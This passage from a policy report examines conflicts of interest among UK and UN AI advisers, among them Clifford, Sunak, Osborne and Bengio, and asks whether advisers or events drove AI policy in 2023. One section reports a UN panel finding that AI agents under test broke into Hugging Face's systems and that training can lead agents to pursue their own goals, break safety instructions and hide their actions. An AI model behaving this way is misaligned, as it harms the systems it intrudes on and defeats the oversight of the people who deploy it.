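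- make no new investments in AI, AI safety tools, computing infrastructure or digital skills, and keep his existing holdings in these fields the same size unless the department's top civil servant agreed to a change;
- stay out of public procurement decisions and of any matter in which he had a financial interest;
- take no part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after the post ended;
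- try to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, within six months, for no more than they were worth when he signed;
- discuss with the top civil servant, on leaving, whether he knew anything confidential that should affect how he invested.

Clifford had sold all his Faculty shares by 12 February, a month after he started. The price cap worked much like the one on Hogarth's sales. He could keep his other stakes. Freezing a holding stops an adviser from trading on inside knowledge, but he still has a reason to want its price to rise.

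The rule about matters in which he had a financial interest was also poorly suited to the job, because almost any advice on AI opportunities could affect a portfolio like his. A strict reading would have left him little to do, so officials presumably applied the rule only to decisions about particular companies.

These conditions came into force four months after his formal work on the plan ended. The register lists none for the period of the review, when he had the most influence over policy.

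### The Hakluyt role

*Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* (Democracy for Sale, January 2025) reported that several of Clifford's interests were missing from the public register. He had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, in June 2024, a month before he began the review. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, had created the fund and reportedly still had an interest in it.

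The department first told the newsletter that Clifford had left Hakluyt Capital, although the fund's website still listed him. The fund then said that he had stepped down that week, after the newsletter started asking questions. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company. He thought the department's measures were managing any conflict, real or perceived.

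The headline said he "did not declare" the role, but the article said it was understood that he had told the department about it and that officials had left it out of the register. If so, the failure was mostly the department's. The next version of the register, in February, still did not mention Hakluyt and listed "None declared" under previous outside roles.

Officials also left out the companies that Clifford part-owned through Entrepreneur First, apparently because they considered the details commercially sensitive. The department had given the same reason for withholding Hogarth's arrangements in 2023. One of the omitted companies was Accurx, which had earned at least £27 million in four years selling messaging and booking software to the National Health Service. Entrepreneur First held about 12% of it for Clifford and other investors. The register listed his unpaid seat on Accurx's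 board but not the stake. Clifford said he had never been involved in any health policy that touched on Accurx's work.

Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the decision not to publish all the interests a "failure of government". When Clifford's plan came out, the missing entries meant readers could not check it against everything he stood to gain from, though none of those entries shows that his advice was biased.

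### September 2026

Clifford stepped down as Starmer's adviser in 2025 but continued to chair ARIA. Parliament had created the agency on the model of DARPA, the American military research agency (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). ARIA had about £800 million to give out, and much of the research it funded involved AI. It was also a customer of Anthropic and other AI developers, whose software it licensed.

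Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) described the expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade that was to handle AI under him. The department was less than two weeks old when its officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic.

They assessed whether he could do both jobs and decided that he could. In August the department's interim top civil servant agreed to terms under which Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

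Clifford started at Anthropic on Tuesday 1 September, according to a news report quoted by Penfrat (2026), and the appointment became public the next day. As managing director for international affairs, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, including Britain's. Explaining his choice in a post quoted by The Stack, he wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

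On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the plan "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the plan, how it would protect ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

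Clifford decided on Sunday 6 September to resign and announced it on Monday. In a post quoted in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), he wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria’s incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to go. Both could be true, since Onwurah's letter had criticised the arrangement without demanding his resignation. Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor.

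Onwurah welcomed the decision but still wanted answers to her questions. That Monday Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent Reynolds six more questions in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told ministers about the job, whether they had considered how it would look to the public, and whether they would publish their assessment. He also complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

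Peers on a House of Lords committee questioned Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, about the agency's partnerships with American firms. She said the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered Onwurah on 18 September, stating when officials had learned of the job and when they had agreed the August terms (McDonald, 2026). He then listed stricter terms for Clifford's last two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. Clifford had to stay out of any decision on the wider AI industry that might help Anthropic disproportionately, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how the measures were working. McDonald was confident in these terms but had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the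 new department handled conflicts of interest.

He did not publish the assessment that had led officials to approve the August arrangement, and he did not answer the question about the limits of recusal. That question mattered most for ARIA. A chair who avoided every decision on AI would miss much of the agency's work, while one who avoided only decisions about Anthropic would still see confidential plans from companies that Anthropic might compete with or buy. The stricter terms also meant that ARIA had to turn down any partnership with a leading AI developer for two months because of its chair.

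The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out that nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly and that no evidence suggests he did. Anthropic said he had not taken part in ARIA's commercial talks with the company and could not see them, because ARIA's executives had handled them separately with outside lawyers.

### Sunak, Osborne and the rules on jobs after office

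Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover former ministers, civil servants and special advisers (political staff whom ministers appoint). The rules are meant to stop these people from profiting from knowledge and contacts gained in government, and to prevent the suspicion that they have, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. One of its last cases was Sunak's, after he accepted paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

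In its letter on Anthropic, *Business appointment application* (2025), ACOBA first considered whether the job could be a reward for something Sunak had done in office. It concluded that nobody could reasonably think so. Sunak had met the company once, at the May 2023 round table, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to Anthropic.

The committee then considered what Sunak knew from his time in government. He had been out of office for 14 months, the government had changed, and AI was moving fast, so most of his information was probably out of date. The committee worried more about his influence. It thought that if he had any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf, it would be "impossible to mitigate the risk of perceived lobbying".

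The committee therefore told Sunak that, for two years from the day he left office, he should not lobby the government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on government bids and contracts. Sunak said he would not advise on British policy at all, though the committee ruled out only advice on unpublished matters and on policies where his role as prime minister would create a conflict. He promised to give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

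Microsoft was arguably the harder case. It had an agreement with the government covering about £9 billion of spending over five years, and it was the largest investor in OpenAI. As prime minister, Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) nevertheless set him the same conditions for Microsoft as for Anthropic.

Sunak's two-year bans on lobbying ran from July 2024, so only about ten months remained when ACOBA wrote to him. They had expired before Clifford joined Anthropic. Sunak must keep privileged information to himself indefinitely, and as an MP he is subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

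Enforcement depended largely on Sunak and his new employers, because ACOBA could advise but not punish. The Ministerial Code required him to follow its advice, and both companies promised in writing to respect the limits. ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Its work on former ministers passed to Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, and its work on senior officials and special advisers passed to the Civil Service Commission, as Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament. Departments still handle most civil servants' applications, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

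The government also planned to make former ministers who seriously broke the rules repay their severance, according to Particle News' *UK scraps Acoba watchdog and unveils Ethics and Integrity Commission*. Severance is normally three months of a minister's salary, which would be a weak deterrent for someone with a well-paid job at an AI company. Isabel Doverty, who had signed Sunak's Anthropic letter as ACOBA's interim chair, warned on her last day that the reforms needed to go further, according to Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair* (2025).

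George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI in January 2026. He leads OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on data centres and the use of AI in public services, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Within weeks he was pitching the programme to government officials, RTÉ reported. The restrictions on him as a former minister had ended in 2018. By 2026 his inside knowledge was long out of date, but his contacts and reputation were still useful.

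| | Work for the company | Time since public office | Main published restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, Anthropic and Microsoft | Internal advice, part-time | 14 months | No lobbying or starting contact with the British government until July 2026; limits on policy advice |
| Osborne, OpenAI | Dealing with governments | More than nine years | None; the two-year period had passed |
| Clifford, Anthropic | Dealing with governments outside North America, full-time | None, as he still chaired ARIA | Recusal and confidentiality at ARIA; no general ban on lobbying |

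Clifford had the most recent contacts of the three, and his job consisted of dealing with governments, yet the published restrictions on his lobbying were much looser than Sunak's. This is probably because he had never been a minister, and the science department had appointed him under the code for board members of public bodies, not as a civil servant or special adviser. The conditions of his post with Starmer required him to discuss future investments when he left, but did not make him wait before joining an AI company.

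### Why a future job is harder to police than shares

Officials can list and value the shares an adviser holds when he takes up a post, and have them sold, as they did with Clifford's stake in Faculty. He cannot declare or sell a future job, because it may be only a hope and he may not yet know which company will offer it. He could recuse himself from decisions about every possible employer, but an adviser on AI would then have to give up most of the work. Conflict rules can apply once he starts negotiating with a company, but the advice that made him attractive may be years old by then.

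Motive is also harder to test. ACOBA asked whether Sunak had made decisions specific to Anthropic. That test can identify a minister who gives one company a contract, but it can easily miss an adviser who stays employable by every developer by recommending policies that please the whole industry. The Action Plan was this kind of policy. Clifford may have written it with no thought of a job, and there is no evidence that Anthropic approached him while he worked for Starmer. Hindsight can also be unfair to advisers. Now that Clifford works for Anthropic, his safety work in 2023 and his growth plan in 2025 can both look like preparation for the job, even though they pushed policy in different directions.

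Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI and jobs, was more worried about competition. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, he wrote that British start-ups would have to compete for government contracts with a lobbyist who had the phone number of every politician and official who mattered. Darling argued that Clifford had gained this access because he was supposed to champion those start-ups.

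Darling wanted a legal cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to working for a company it affects. If the period lasted two years and began on Clifford's last day at ARIA, he could not have joined Anthropic before November 2028. The delay would have made his contacts and knowledge less valuable to the company. Such a rule would also have made public service much less attractive to people with careers in AI, whom governments already struggle to recruit.

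## Scientific panels for governments and the United Nations

Governments have also turned to international groups of scientists, hoping for advice on AI that no single company or minister controls. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain has organised since 2023, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The United Nations appointed its own panel of 40 experts in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has chaired the report and now co-chairs the UN panel. Much of the argument about conflicts of interest in these bodies concerns him.

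### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government (2023) announced that it had commissioned Bengio to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. According to the UK government (2025), the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat and will continue to do so until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

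Under the UK government's published procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides what the report covers, chooses the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on the content, including the wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views added in a footnote or an appendix. The report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations, which limits what anyone could gain by influencing it.

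By July 2025 the advisory panel had seats for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Most of the members named in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice were officials or academics, but Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, the managing director of LobsterTel. Nobody on the list worked for a leading AI developer.

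The procedures' only provision on interests is a general principle that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They do not define an interest, require anyone to declare one, or set out when a writer or the chair should stand aside. Nobody can overrule the chair on the text, but the procedures set no conditions for him like those Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford accepted.

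### The contracts with Mila

The British government paid Mila, the AI research institute Bengio founded in Montreal, to employ the staff he needed to produce the report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave Mila a £200,000 contract in August 2024 without inviting other bids. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) states that, for technical reasons, only Mila could supply the services.

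In April 2025 the department said it would give Mila another £720,000 for the next report, again without competition, and it confirmed the award on 19 May. Its fullest explanation is in the April notice, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). Officials cited "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report" and argued that the writers had to answer to him, which they said was possible only by hiring them through his own organisation. They also praised Mila's expertise in AI safety and described Bengio as Mila's director.

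This reasoning is practical but somewhat circular, because ministers had appointed Bengio directly and his appointment then became the main reason no other organisation could compete for the work. Another university could presumably have employed the writers and had them report to Bengio, though that would have been clumsier. The contract was for technical writers, designers, proofreaders and similar staff, and neither 2025 notice records a payment to Bengio himself.

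The UK AI Security Institute has its own interest in the report, because ministers are more likely to fund the institute if scientists conclude that advanced AI is dangerous. Bengio has the final say over the text, which partly protects the report from pressure by the institute.

The April notice confirms that officials prepared a conflicts assessment, but gives no details. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an article on Bengio's overlapping roles, reports that someone in the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. A minister replied that the Procurement Act 2023 required only confirmation that the department had carried out an assessment. The public had been in the same position over Hogarth's investments in 2023.

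### The grant to LawZero

The UK AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Bengio joined its advisory board when the project began in July 2025. The other members included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI later committed about £5.6 million and that Microsoft also joined the backers.

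One of the first 60 grants went to a project that Bengio leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero is trying to develop Scientist AI, a system that the UK AI Security Institute describes as "safe-by-design". The institute named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant.

In October 2026 the government was asked in the House of Lords how much LawZero had received, what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, and how the board's members had declared interests and recused themselves. According to Kahl, the government answered that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the part about declarations and recusal.

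The answer about grant selection is consistent with the institute's own account that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. LawZero's grant was about one and a half times the average of £450,000, which is unremarkable for a programme that planned to offer grants of up to £1 million in its next round.

Kahl points out that an adviser might also influence a programme by helping to set its priorities before anyone applies. The board's stated job was to guide the programme's direction, but the institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so the members could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand. Fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded, so even a slight preference for one line of research could have decided who won. The government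 could settle the matter by saying whether it consulted Bengio and what interests he declared.

Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which also backs the Alignment Project. Kahl argues that each institution checks only its own decision, such as a contract or a grant application, and that nobody has to examine how the roles affect one another. He presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. The official notices support his account of the £720,000 contract, and the lack of an answer about declarations is the strongest part of his case.

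### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, as an earlier advisory body had recommended. That body's members included Jaan Tallinn and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a list and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it. The UN's *FAQ* lists the selection criteria as expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, with no more than two members of any nationality. The members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal. Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight", Euronews reported. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and the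 Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists several people who work for technology companies:

- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. She also served on the French government's committee on generative AI, to which Cédric O belonged.
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
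- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, where he works on alignment and the governance of frontier AI.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce.
- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI.

Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, now directs a research laboratory in China. The list does not show whether he still owns Alibaba shares, but a published declaration would.

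During the negotiations, governments readily agreed that the panel should be free of influence from big technology companies, but they disagreed about their own influence. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and that richer countries strongly opposed this. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs write and administer those procedures. Bengio and Ressa therefore help to write and apply conflict rules that cover themselves.

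Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl, who regards the panel as an example of good practice, writes that the UN assessed these disclosures before nominating anyone and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. UN staff support the panel but cannot review or approve its findings. The office of Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat. Oweke says governments had not wanted that office to have the role.

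### What the critics said in 2026

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 for a UN meeting in Geneva. Within days, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that readers had no way to check whether the panel was independent. They said they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity.

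They first objected to the lack of detail about money and interests. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder. It did not give the amounts or any conditions on the gifts, and it contained no declarations of interest by individual members. A reader cannot tell from the names alone whether one funder pays for most of the panel's work or could end it by withdrawing.

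Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relied heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them to describe what AI can do. A company looking for investors may exaggerate its model's abilities, and a company worried about regulation may understate its dangers. The criticism is weaker for one of their examples, estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling, because the best-known estimates come from METR, which refuses money from AI companies. But a panel that has to publish every year on such a fast-moving subject will struggle to avoid developers' data altogether, so it needs to explain how it corrects for their interests.

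Their third complaint was that the report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the harms and inequalities of existing systems, without explaining why. They wrote that these priorities "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members. But most members work on other subjects, including children's rights, public health and African languages, and only a few mention AI safety in their UN profiles. The others may have found the evidence on catastrophic risk persuasive, or they may have deferred to a famous co-chair. A published account of how the panel ranked its topics would help readers tell which.

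The article disclosed that Dignum herself served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

A week later the same site published a different complaint. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train it, although the panel wrote in its report that harm comes mainly from design and deployment decisions. Such vague language would suit companies that want to avoid blame, but it could also have come from trying to find wording that 40 people would accept. The panel also drew on earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU.

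In September the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems the panel had assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The headline quotes only one word from the UN, "conflicts", which doesn't show when officials learned about the conflicts. Officials followed the procedure that Kahl describes if they knew about a member's interest before the appointment and agreed how to manage it, but the procedure failed if they learned about it from a newspaper. The UN could show which happened by publishing the declarations and any recusals it agreed to.

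### How other scientific bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compared the UN panel with three older bodies that also depend on outside experts.

| Body | What happens to an expert's declaration of interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | The organisation discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
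| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The form stays confidential, and a standing committee reviews it |
| UN panel on AI | The UN assessed declarations before nominating members, but the July report included none |
| International AI Safety Report | The procedures call for transparency about interests but describe no declaration or review |

The UN panel's practice on conflicts of interest is closest to the IPCC's, but Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to add a standing conflicts committee, with rules on recusal, and to publish every member's declaration. Member governments also write the IPCC's conflict rules, while the UN panel's leaders write their own. But governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

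One argument for confidentiality is that the panel's members are unpaid, and some good candidates might refuse to join if they had to publish their finances. But the European Medicines Agency recruits experts who agree to publish theirs. It also generally excludes people who currently work for drug companies. A similar rule for AI companies would keep Barral, Tadesse, Nickel and Savarese off the AI panel, but such a ban makes more sense for an agency that assesses particular products for approval than for a panel that summarises research and cannot make rules.

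### How each kind of tie could affect the findings

A member who works for an AI company might soften a passage about that company, keep an awkward subject off the agenda, or trust the company's own data too readily. Four such members out of 40 could not outvote the others, but they might still persuade colleagues who wanted a broad consensus to accept milder wording.

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, was critical of the industry. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly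 break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities.

This is fairly good evidence that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI did not protect OpenAI from criticism, even with a Microsoft employee on the panel. It is weaker evidence about the members from Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employers compete with OpenAI. A brief on a failure at one of those two companies would be a better test of those members.

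A tie to a donor who worries about AI safety would probably bias the choice of subjects more than the treatment of companies. LawZero began in 2025 with about $30 million from donors who included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Some of that money came from people who had also invested in Anthropic. But Bengio had signed the pause letter two years earlier, so these donors cannot have given him his views. He has also criticized the industry, telling the Geneva meeting that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. A scientist who depends on such donors might still hesitate to conclude that catastrophic risk had received too much attention.

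Bengio's research programme is the tie most likely to bias a finding in a predictable direction. LawZero argues for Scientist AI on the grounds that the usual ways of building AI are unsafe. When a panel he co-chairs finds that current training methods can produce agents with goals of their own, that finding strengthens the argument for funding LawZero's alternative. The finding may well be correct, and he presumably founded LawZero because he already believed it. Most scientists who assess their own field have a similar interest in seeing their approach succeed, and a panel that excluded all of them would have few experts.

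Another difficulty is that the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report involve some of the same people. Bengio has led both. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, sits on the panel and was India's adviser on the report, while Gill coordinates the panel's secretariat and was the UN's adviser on the report. Agreement between the panel and the report is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be, though policymakers might treat either as independent confirmation of the other.

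Recusal would address much of the problem posed by Bengio's research interests while retaining his expertise. He could let someone else decide the final wording of passages about competing approaches to AI safety, including his own. On the UN panel, Ressa or a vice-chair could do this. The published procedures of the International AI Safety Report do not name anyone who could.

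## Did advisers or events change government policy?

Critics of industry-linked advisers usually assume that the advisers changed government policy. The rival explanation is that governments would have acted anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The public grew alarmed, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On this view, prime ministers would have known that AI had become important without hearing it from an investor or a donor's grantee.

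The two explanations overlap, because some of the advisers' allies helped create the events. Two nonprofits with donors who owned AI shares organised the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio formed their own views about AI, but these groups gave them a text to sign and chose when to release it.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed a model in 1984 that helps to separate the two explanations. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, describes it as three partly independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government must deal with, often after a striking event or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before any politician wants one, and drop those that look unworkable or unacceptable.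 The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people try to attach their favourite proposals to the current problem.

Advisers can seldom create an opportunity for new policy, but they can have a proposal ready and persuade a minister to see an ambiguous event as one kind of problem rather than another. ChatGPT's release was a very ambiguous event, which politicians could have treated as a threat to jobs, copyright, schools or elections, or as an early sign of machines that nobody could control. The claim that advisers put existential risk on the agenda therefore contains two claims: that they made governments act on AI in 2023, and that they made governments act on this particular danger with these particular measures.

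Schiff applied the model to 63 strategy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Officials often mentioned the ethics of AI but rarely proposed specific measures, perhaps because the available ideas seemed technically unworkable or clashed with American values. He concluded that campaigners who turned their concerns into concrete proposals might find officials receptive. His documents predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show who used the window of 2023. But people worried about frontier AI did offer concrete proposals, such as computing thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities.

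### Attention before and after ChatGPT

Legislators were losing interest in AI before ChatGPT came out. Mentions of AI in the parliamentary proceedings of 81 countries fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of Stanford's AI Index. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), covered 80 countries and found a rise from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. AI bills proposed in the US Congress more than doubled, to 181, although only one passed. Most of these countries had no adviser like Ian Hogarth, so the rise in attention probably did not depend on such people.

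Britain had the most mentions of artificial intelligence in 2023, with 405, up from 146 in the earlier edition. The American figure rose from 138 to 240, about the same rate as the total. Britain's faster growth could reflect the influence of its advisers, but hosting a summit may also have led to more discussion in parliament. The index counts every use of the words "artificial intelligence", whether the speech is about hospital software or human extinction.

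The effect of news coverage is also hard to establish. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a very large increase in articles on AI and a more cautious, even alarmist tone, but its method could not establish what caused these changes. Earlier research cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, suggests that leading politicians and news editors influence each other, so political attention can lead to coverage as well as result from it.

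Polls come closer to measuring fear of extinction. Monmouth University (2023) surveyed Americans in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before either public letter. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a British survey from around the time of the extinction statement. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives yearly figures for the United States.

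| Poll | Respondents who said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, US | They were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% (April 2015) | 55% (January 2023) |
| YouGov, Britain | AI was among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) |
| YouGov, Britain | The government should have contingency plans for threats from AI | 44% (2022) | 64% (mid-2023) |
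| Pew Research Center, US | They were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) |

The Monmouth poll is the best evidence that fear came before the letters. But its two surveys were nearly eight years apart, and people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried than people who had heard little or nothing, which is odd if ChatGPT had frightened them. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reported a mid-May Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans held that view. The poll came before the extinction statement, but the pause letter had already been in the news for weeks.

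These questions also prompted people to think about extinction. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, asked people to name possible causes of extinction themselves, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to Rethink Priorities. During the Bletchley summit, 18% of Britons said that AI made them think first of humanity's survival, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs (YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*). Public opinion gave Rishi Sunak a reason to act on AI, but little reason to hold a summit about catastrophe, which the Institute for Government thought unlikely to win many votes.

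### Britain between March and June 2023

The order of events inside the British government is better evidence of what changed policy than yearly counts are. In their March 2023 white paper, ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models. ChatGPT had been out for four months by then, and GPT-4 for two weeks, so the release of capable models had not been enough to change the policy.

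*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk with Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one two weeks later and appointed Hogarth eleven days after that. Hogarth's essay in April may have influenced him, but Hogarth held no post when Sunak decided on the summit. If people outside government gave Sunak the idea, they were more likely the companies' chief executives than the advisers he appointed afterwards.

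In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. In Kingdon's terms, the summit proposal was already in the policy stream, and five years later Sunak used it for a different problem. Existential risk was not entirely new to officials either, since the 2021 national AI strategy had ended with plans for some work on catastrophic dangers.

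Ritchie and his co-authors work for, or wrote for, the Centre for the Governance of AI. One of them, Markus Anderljung, led the "Frontier AI Regulation" paper that reached Downing Street, so he is partly writing about his own influence. In their history, ChatGPT is the turning point. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, likewise concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, but she gives more weight to the framing of that crisis as a threat to humanity. She sees the ability to set the agenda in this way as a form of power.

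Events alone do not explain why the British and American governments gave extinction different prominence, since both had seen the same models and read the same letters. While Sunak's guests met at Bletchley, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London in which she called the threats to humanity's existence profound but said other harms from AI "to many people, also feel existential". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reads the speech as an implicit answer to Sunak's agenda.

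### China and other governments without these advisers

If advisers caused governments to pay more attention to existential risk, governments without them should have paid less. An early comparison is the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan led and which Ulnicane, in *Governance fix*, counts among the first international initiatives on generative AI. In May 2023 the G7 leaders asked for discussions on copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not extinction. But by October the G7's code of conduct for developers also covered weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves. Britain and the United States are both G7 members, so they could have brought their advisers' ideas into the process.

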